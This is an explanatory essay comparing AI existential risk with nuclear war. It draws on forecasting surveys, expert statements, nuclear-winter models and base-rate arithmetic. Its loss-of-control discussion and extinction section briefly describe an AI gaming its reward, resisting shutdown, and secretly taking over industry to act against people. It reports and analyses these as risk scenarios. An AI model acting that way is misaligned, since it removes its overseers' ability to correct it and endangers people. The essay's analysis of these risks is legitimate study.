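# Comparing AI risk with nuclear weapons and other existential risks

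## Identify which claim the comparison makes

Some people who fear artificial intelligence (AI) compare it to nuclear weapons to argue for treaties and inspections, while people who don't fear it argue that humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years and can presumably live with AI too. Both groups use the comparison to make several different claims, and evidence that settles one claim may have no bearing on the others.

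### Existential risk and the routes to it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity without ending it. Many writers put the threshold at 10%, or a little over 800 million deaths today.

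A global catastrophe can fall far short of an existential one. To cause extinction, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and outrun the human ability to learn and respond. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research institute RAND, estimated in 1960 that a nuclear war might kill 160 million Americans and at least as many Soviet citizens, over a tenth of the three billion people then alive. Yet he expected "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors", a line that appalled the reviewer James Newman, as Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* recounts. Kahn was predicting a global catastrophe that would not be existential.

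An AI catastrophe is an existential or global catastrophe that AI causes, and it could come about by three routes:

- **Loss of control.** People build a system that pursues goals they did not intend (misalignment) and then cannot correct it or switch it off. The worry mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives a small example of the underlying fault: developers trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. In a far more capable system the unintended behaviour could include resisting shutdown, since a system that people have switched off cannot reach its goal.
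- **Misuse.** A person, group or state deliberately uses AI to do mass harm, for instance to design a pathogen.
- **AI-driven war.** AI in weapons, warning systems or military planning starts or widens a war that people would otherwise have avoided.

### The bomb, deterrence and second-strike forces

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of metal, most of these neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. A weapon uses conventional explosives to drive two lumps together or squeeze one until it is very dense, so that each split causes more than one other and the reaction multiplies within about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as roughly 15,000 tons of TNT.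 Thermonuclear weapons use a fission explosion to ignite hydrogen fuel and can release hundreds of times more. The hard part of making a bomb is getting the enriched uranium or plutonium, because less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and separating it takes a large industrial plant. Blast, heat and radiation kill people near the target. Smoke from burning cities could also dim the sun and ruin harvests, causing famine even in countries that no bomb had hit.

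Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. The attacker has to believe that its victim could retaliate, would retaliate, and would know whom to hit. In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared the United States and the Soviet Union to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so it is hard to see why anyone should believe one. Kluth retells the economist Thomas Schelling's answer in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. Schelling imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can behave in ways that make an accidental spark more likely, and the other may back down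 to avoid it. On this account, deterrence works partly because accidental war is a real danger.

A threat to retaliate deters little if the first attack would destroy the forces needed to retaliate. A second-strike capability consists of nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate, such as submarines hidden at sea, missiles on trucks that keep moving, and missiles in silos under thick concrete. It protects against a counterforce attack, which aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can launch them. In a crisis, both sides can safely wait if neither could win by such an attack, but if both could, each would have a reason to fire first and to suspect the other of considering it.

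### How the comparison became common

Elon Musk made the comparison as early as August 2014, when he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*). He went further at South by Southwest in March 2018, saying that the danger of AI exceeds that of nuclear warheads "by a lot", as ScienceAlert reported. People usually quote him without the qualification he made. Syrmopoulos's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’* also reports him saying that narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, poses no risk to the species, but that digital superintelligence does.

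The comparison reached a much wider public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the chance of AI wiping out humanity, "alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Those who signed included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but "notably not Meta", according to the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and said they hoped to open up discussion.

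The word "alongside" in the Center for AI Safety's statement puts AI on a list of priorities without ranking them. Someone who thought extinction from AI a tenth as likely as nuclear war could have signed it in good conscience. That person could not have agreed with headlines that, within a day, presented the two risks as equal in size. The organisers' own announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), described the risk in its headline as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's headline was *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*.

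Critics quickly objected. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, June 2023). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of AI, saw "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" in the warnings (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023).

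*AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) describes a February 2024 panel in Cannes where LeCun and others debated the nuclear analogy. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in AI development, said that humanity has decided to handle some things carefully, including open-source nuclear research. Francesca Rossi of IBM objected that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. LeCun agreed and called the analogy "ridiculous", saying that AI exists to make people smarter while nuclear weapons "are designed to wipe out entire cities". Brakel answered that he was talking about a possible disaster and had never claimed that one was certain.

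LeCun's contrast is about purpose. It is relevant to the test he proposed, whether humanity would be better off with the technology, but much less relevant to Brakel's subject, how bad the worst accident or misuse could be.

By 2026 the comparison had become "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric and the media, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a site on military strategy. The essay's examples come mostly from Washington. A 2024 report to Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison has also spread well beyond Washington. In a May 2026 speech, Pope Leo XIV (2026) went straight from nuclear disarmament to saying that AI must itself be "disarmed".

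### Claims about size

A claim about size ranks the two risks. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made one in October 2026 when he called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons in an interview with the Vatican newspaper, as Secolo d'Italia's *IA, parla Bill Gates* (2026) reported. Musk made a similar claim in 2018, but he was talking about the end of the species, and Gates had a smaller disaster in mind. According to Virgilio's *Bill Gates e i rischi dell'AI tra bioterrorismo e attacchi hacker*, Gates thinks AI has already given a bioterrorist the power to kill hundreds of millions of people, and for now he worries more about criminals using AI than about a system escaping control. A few weeks earlier, Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, had reported a higher figure from him. A billion deaths would be about 12% of humanity, which counts as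 a global catastrophe, but several hundred million would fall short of that threshold.

The choice of measure can also change the ranking. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study of 17 threats to human health up to 2100. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported that the study put only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI in its top tier, for threats that could cause extinction, and called both unlikely. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026) has a headline that translates as "AI more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity", but placing both threats in the same tier does not show that one is more likely than the other to do so.

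The commission put the healthy years of life lost to illness, disability and early death at 10.4 billion for malicious AI and about 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość. Alarmujący raport „The Lancet”* reports that the same measure gives 23.1 billion for obesity, and that the researchers stressed how uncertain the AI figure is. The higher figure for obesity doesn't show that it threatens the species more than nuclear war does. The AI figure is also too low to be the full toll of extinction, because eight billion people losing thirty healthy years each would lose 240 billion in total. It must describe a smaller event, or an extinction that the researchers discounted for being improbable or far off.

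Comparing the size of two risks requires a probability and a death toll for each, estimated for the same outcome, over the same period and on the same measure. The relevant evidence includes experiments on how much AI helps people make a pathogen, for AI-assisted bioterrorism, and models of smoke and its effect on harvests, for nuclear war. The history of arms control treaties does not settle which risk is larger.

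### Claims from precedent

That history matters for the claim from precedent, which is that we will succeed or fail at managing AI as we did with the bomb. Gates, then an optimist, gave an example in July 2023, when he wrote that the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of the bomb, "has its faults" but had prevented the all-out nuclear war his generation feared. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reports his conclusion that "we can learn from what's worked in the past".

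The argument has three premises: no all-out nuclear war has happened, the regime is the reason, and AI resembles the bomb in whatever respects made the regime work. Only the first is beyond dispute. Someone who doubts the second can credit deterrence or luck instead. The evidence on the second premise is historical and includes how close past near misses came to nuclear use. Testing the third requires comparing the two technologies.

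People who cite the same precedent can also differ in how much they fear AI. Two months before Gates's essay, Hinton had pointed to the same nuclear treaties to explain why AI needed global rules, according to Fortune (2023), but he feared AI and Gates at that time did not. LeCun rejects the nuclear precedent and argues from turbojets instead. TechSpot quotes him as saying that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, and engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. His argument has the same form as Gates's and needs the same kind of support.

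Gates has since dropped his precedent for jobs but kept it for oversight. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he argued in August 2026 that the analogy with earlier technological revolutions fails because those took generations and eventually created new work for human minds, which AI can replace. He still wanted an international organisation with elements taken from the nuclear field. These positions are consistent, because a precedent can hold in one respect and fail in another.

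### Claims about interaction

A claim about interaction is that nuclear weapons change what AI can do to us, or that AI changes how likely someone is to use nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists spent 18 months on the question with the Future of Life Institute and concluded in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026) similarly argues that AI probably will not end the world by itself, but may make it easier for people to set off a catastrophe they cannot control.

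The evidence relevant to this claim concerns where armed forces use AI in the chain from warning to launch, how officers treat its advice, whether it could help find hidden submarines, and how a nuclear-armed state would react to a rival close to superintelligence. Because the two risks interact, they also can't be ranked simply. If a faulty AI warning system set off a nuclear war, the deaths would count toward both risks, and anyone comparing the two totals would count them twice.

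### A slide from size to interaction

Speakers often move from one of these claims to another without noticing. Angela Kellett, who began her career in nuclear non-proliferation, does this in two sentences of the Federation's essay. She asks which technology "could be more dangerous" than a weapon that one person could use to kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people by pressing a button. She answers "Enter Artificial Intelligence", because AI "has supercharged the threat of nuclear weapons" and other existential risks. This claim about interaction may well be true, but it does not answer her question, which was about size.

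Suppose the chance of nuclear war this century were 10% without AI and 15% with it. AI would have increased the risk by half but would account for only 5 of the 15 percentage points, so nuclear weapons would remain the greater danger. If AI raised the chance to 30%, it would account for 20 of the 30 points, and Kellett's answer would hold. She could also count the risk AI adds through pandemics and cyberattacks. Either way, she would need to replace "supercharged" with an estimate of how much risk AI adds.

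The difference also matters for policy. All the added points in the example depend on nuclear arsenals existing, so governments could remove some of those points by cutting warheads or keeping AI out of launch decisions. Neither step would do much against the superintelligence that Musk had in mind, or against a terrorist with an engineered virus.

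## Compare probabilities for the same outcome

People often drop the deadline or the outcome when they repeat a published probability of catastrophe, and a ranking of AI against nuclear war then compares different periods or different outcomes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the summary at the top of the article, the phrase is "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

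People also sometimes quote a probability for a different outcome from the one it was given for. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with present methods, told TVW, a Washington State broadcaster, that the median AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the researchers had answered a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, so someone who expected AI to leave everybody alive but powerless could have given the same 10%.

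### Who estimated what

The oldest side-by-side estimates still cited come from an informal survey at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants how likely each of eight threats was to kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. The median estimate for extinction was 5% for superintelligent AI, 1% for nuclear war and 5% for molecular nanotechnology weapons, which hardly anyone ranks that high today. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had left out people who skipped a question, some of whom may have meant zero.

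Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published the best-known table of these estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These are his own judgements, and he offered them as orders of magnitude. They also allow for the precautions he expected people to take.

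Both of those are now dated, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament nearly is too. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran it from June to October 2022, and entries closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts in various fields. They made their forecasts, argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised.

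AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023 and analysed answers from 1,580. The question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes in full from the earlier round, is about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and sets no date. The median answer in 2024 was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The middle half of the 2024 answers ran from 1% to 25%. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field agrees on nothing.

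The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. In spring 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100. The median AI expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 2.4%, according to a Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr. Both groups roughly doubled their answers when the institute told them to assume rapid AI progress.

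| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 1% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| AI experts on AI, nuclear experts on nuclear war, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% | – |
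| AI experts, spring 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dead | 2100 | 5% | – |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dead | 2100 | 2.4% | – |

The last three rows have no nuclear figure, so they can't support a ranking on their own. The factor of 100 between the 10% from AI Impacts and Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war means very little, because the two estimates come from different people in different years and refer to different outcomes.

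Survey results depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the speakers began, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. That audience wasn't a representative sample, but the AI Impacts respondents also selected themselves, and only one in ten of the researchers invited replied. The direction of the bias isn't obvious. People worried about AI may be more willing to answer, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists about what the field can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names.

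### The ranking reverses, for some forecasters

The tournament is the most useful of these sources for a comparison because the same superforecasters answered matching questions about AI and nuclear weapons. The forecasters estimated the chance that each would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance that each would cause extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. All figures below are medians. Those for AI come from a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, and those for nuclear weapons come from the institute's nuclear report.

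| Outcome and deadline | AI, superforecasters | Nuclear, superforecasters | AI, AI experts | Nuclear, nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% dead by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| Over 10% dead by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Over 10% dead by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
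| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The experts thought AI was the more likely cause of both, by a factor of 1.5 for mass death and 5.5 for extinction. The experts' comparison is less reliable, though, because about 30 AI specialists estimated the risk from AI and 13 nuclear specialists estimated the risk from nuclear weapons, and each group may worry more about its own subject.

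A little arithmetic explains the reversal. Extinction requires a catastrophe first, so

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe).

Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe gives an estimate of the share of catastrophes that would cause human extinction. It is about 18% for AI (0.38% divided by 2.13%) and a little under 2% for nuclear weapons (0.074% divided by 4%). The estimate is crude because the median forecaster may be a different person on each question, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. On these figures, a nuclear catastrophe is about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but an AI catastrophe is nearly ten times as likely to cause extinction, so extinction from AI is about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

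Participants at the 2008 conference gave estimates that followed the same pattern. They thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people (10% against 5%) but a fifth as likely to kill everyone (1% against 5%). They gave AI the same probability for both outcomes, apparently because they believed that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

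An AI catastrophe might be much more likely than a nuclear war to kill everyone because a misaligned AI could have a reason to act against survivors. In a nuclear war, the weapons run out and nobody then hunts for the people who are left. Some of the tournament's teams argued that an AI could try to stop people from shutting it down, or could use up resources that humans need, and that it might need to succeed only once. Others replied that the logistics would be extremely hard, people would defend themselves, and an AI would gain little from the effort of killing millions of people in remote places.

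The argument for a higher figure mostly concerns loss of control and doesn't apply to AI-driven war. In the 2026 survey, forecasters listed nuclear escalation triggered by AI among the ways that AI could kill a tenth of humanity, alongside engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and a system that turns on people. If AI did set off a nuclear war, the chance of extinction would presumably be closer to one in fifty than to one in six. An overall figure for AI averages over routes that differ this much in their chance of extinction.

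The deadline can also reverse the ranking. In 2022, the superforecasters considered nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but AI three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it by 2050. The AI experts and nuclear experts reversed their rankings in the same way for mass death, presumably because thousands of warheads already existed, while the AI systems that forecasters feared did not.

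In 2026, superforecasters gave a 0.1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, ten times the 2022 figure, with four years left instead of eight. Their estimate for 2100 barely changed, rising from 2.13% to 2.4%, while AI experts' estimate fell from 12% to 5%. The panels differ and the wording may too, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that forecasters as a group have become steadily more alarmed about the century as a whole.

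Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI above nuclear war, but Ord's AI figure is 100 times his nuclear figure, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs. Hadshar and the institute therefore overstate the agreement on these two risks when they write that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks, if not on their size. Part of the gap could come from Ord's wider definition, which includes a future in which people survive under an AI's control. The tournament had no question about that outcome, which AI Impacts groups with extinction.

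### Why nuclear war scores low on extinction

Killing everyone with nuclear weapons is hard. The tournament's forecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live in places no one would target, such as Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. These people would escape the blast and radiation but might starve.

Sunlight heats the soot from burning cities, and the warmed air carries it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out in days or weeks. The soot can then block sunlight and reduce harvests for years. Researchers call this a nuclear winter.

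Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, modelled how six amounts of soot from nuclear war would affect the climate, crops and fisheries, assuming that international trade in food had stopped. In the smallest scenario, India and Pakistan used 100 weapons of about the Hiroshima size, which produced 5 million tonnes of soot. About 27 million people died directly, and about 255 million more had no food by the end of the second year. With 16 million tonnes of soot, about 930 million people had no food by then. In the largest scenario, the United States, its allies and Russia used 4,400 weapons, which produced 150 million tonnes of soot. That war killed 360 million people directly and left more than 5 billion without food.

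Even the largest of these wars directly killed fewer than half as many people as the tournament's 10% threshold for a global catastrophe requires. Five of the six wars would meet that threshold once famine deaths are included, but none would without the famine or a comparable collapse of medicine, power and transport. The worst case still falls short of extinction, the tournament's other outcome, because roughly a billion people survive. The models put Australia and New Zealand among the places best able to feed themselves.

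Researchers have questioned each link in this chain. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low in the atmosphere, where it would have little effect on the climate. Alan Robock, who later worked on the *Nature Food* study, and two colleagues objected that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. The amount of fuel matters because a dense city centre burns hotter than a suburb, and a hotter fire lifts its smoke higher. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies review requested by Congress, found large uncertainties throughout the chain, from what would burn to how societies would cope, and called for better data and models.

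The tournament's forecasters disagreed about the same models. Some believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Some suspected the researchers' motives because many of the researchers have campaigned for arms control, although one team admitted that it couldn't tell whether the campaigning had led to the frightening models or the models had led to the campaigning. The nuclear experts' probability of mass death was twice the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction was seven times as high. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about what the soot would do after a war than about whether a war would happen.

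If the doubters are right, nuclear war is less likely to kill a tenth of humanity and may well rank below AI on that measure as well as on extinction. If Xia and colleagues are right, a nuclear war would be much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but extinction would remain remote because a billion survivors is far above the extinction threshold of 5,000. Nuclear war would not rank first for extinction by 2100 in either case.

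### Whether AI could cause extinction at all

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at RAND, took up that question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They examined several routes by which an AI might kill everyone and looked for a reason each had to fail, but they didn't estimate a probability. They concluded that extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about but that they couldn't exclude it. An AI would need the goal of destroying humanity and control of physical systems that could keep running without human upkeep.

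A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine sceptical of forecasts of doom in general, criticises the study's reasoning. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear weapons because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though perhaps enough to kill billions, but it did not rule out extinction through deliberate changes to the climate. The essay objects that an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet could presumably also make more warheads.

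The objection is fair, but it hardly supports the essay's side. If it is right, RAND was wrong to dismiss the nuclear route, and AI could cause extinction in more ways than the study allowed. The sceptic instead needs a reason why no AI could take over that much industry unnoticed, and such reasons exist. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, argues that AI depends on people for mines, power stations, chip factories and repairs, and would destroy itself by destroying people. Building an economy that could do without humans would take many visible steps, and people could intervene at each. This argument is strongest against a sudden catastrophe in the near future. It is weaker for 2100, because people may by then have automated much of that work for ordinary commercial reasons.

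### Whether the numbers mean anything

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that a probability can be based on a count of similar past cases, as an insurer's is, or on a tested theory, as an astronomer's is for an asteroid on a known orbit. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no tested theory for predicting it, so the estimates rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

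We can usually judge forecasters by checking their forecasts against events, but this check is very weak when the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen. The usual scoring method squares the error, so the first forecaster loses 0.0001 points and the second loses practically nothing. One mediocre election forecast would outweigh that difference, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

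The nuclear estimates are also judgements, only slightly better grounded in history than the AI estimates. Forecasters in the tournament could look back on 77 years with nuclear weapons. Most took the base rate of a nuclear catastrophe as zero. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses, while others set those aside because they happened in a world war. One team wrote that this choice alone could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

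The public's answers give more cause for doubt. In a survey that ran alongside the tournament, the median member of the public gave human extinction a 5% chance when asked for a percentage. When asked for odds and shown different examples, people gave about 1 in 15 million. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* focused on this result. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters much less, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The employee conceded, however, that low-probability forecasting is "very little studied". A critic answered that an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be a factor of a thousand.

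This objection casts more doubt on the size of the estimates than on their order. If asking for percentages inflates all small risks by the same factor, the AI and nuclear estimates are both too high, but their ratio is unchanged. There is some evidence of a shared bias like this, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics. This is a good reason to compare risks only within one group of people. But the comparison doesn't help someone who needs the probability itself, for instance to decide how long a delay in AI development would be justified.

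The institute also checks the forecasts against what happens. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had known answers, and superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. More questions fall due in 2030 and 2050, and the institute hopes to learn whether people who do well on the near questions also do well on the far ones, which isn't yet known. The lack of data on long-range forecasters is one of the main complaints in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post by someone who would like to rely on such forecasts but feels unable to. The results so far don't give a reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk of extinction by AI, and the two estimates differ by a factor of eight.

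The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, on the theory that people who understand the other side judge better. The top fifth of superforecasters on this test put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters overall. The five best AI experts put it at 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts overall. These results give sceptics some support, but superforecasters did well on the test mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to each other a lot.

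Discussion didn't close the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument, with financial rewards for persuading people, barely moved either side. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Some of the disagreement is about timing. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters raised their figure for extinction from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even under that assumption, the experts' figure was six times the superforecasters'.

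Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right, the alternative still relies on probabilities. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and conclude that it should not be a global priority in line with nuclear war. That conclusion depends on a low probability as much as Hubinger's alarm depends on a high one, and it rests on the same sort of judgement. They also liken the case for concern to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else however improbable it is. The comparison is a good objection to worrying about a one-in-a-trillion chance, but it doesn't fit the superforecasters' 0.38% (about one in 260) or the higher figures from AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton seems to doubt such estimates and still accept one. He told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a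 decade, and that 10% was not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The Breakthrough Journal's essay proposes giving up the extinction question and examining particular routes to lesser catastrophes, such as the use of AI in building bioweapons. People can investigate a route without agreeing on an overall probability. Under this standard, the relevant forecasts are in the top half of the tournament's table instead of the bottom half. In the top half, superforecasters rank nuclear weapons above AI, and the experts do the reverse.

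The tournament's participants also did not treat the ranking as a list of priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. In the closing survey, the institute also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, and the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar and the institute suggest that the superforecasters saw AI as the more neglected risk, in which case their answer to the $10,000 question would reflect existing spending as well as danger.

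## Work out what past survival and false alarms show

How much we can learn from a disaster that didn't happen depends on how likely it was. People who think others fear AI too much often cite such disasters. They argue that humanity has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 and can therefore live with AI, or that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. For nuclear war, simple arithmetic helps us work out how much we can learn from having avoided it so far.

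### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose, to begin with, that each of the 81 years since then carried the same risk, like repeated tosses of one weighted coin. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the weighting from a run of tosses. Before looking at the record, treat every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each quiet year then counts against the high values, which would probably have produced an attack by now. After n years with s attacks, the average of all the values, weighted by how well each fits the record, is

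(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no attacks in 81 years, this comes to 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

The record also puts a rough upper limit on the risk. If the annual risk is p, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and through 81 years in a row is (1 − p)^81. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. If the true risk were any higher, the chance of getting through all 81 years would have been less than one in twenty.

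There is no matching floor, because a risk of zero fits the record perfectly. But some quite high risks fit it reasonably well too:

| True risk of nuclear use per year | Chance of 81 years without any | Chance of at least one use in the next 81 years, at the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 33% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 2% | 19% | 81% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 95% |

If the risk were 1% a year, our chance of surviving this long would have been slightly less than even, so our survival would not be surprising. The record is only about twice as likely at 0.1% a year as at 1%. Someone who began undecided between those two figures should now favour the lower one by about two to one, which is weak evidence from eight decades. Laplace's rule, applied to the next 81 years, still gives roughly an even chance of at least one nuclear attack.

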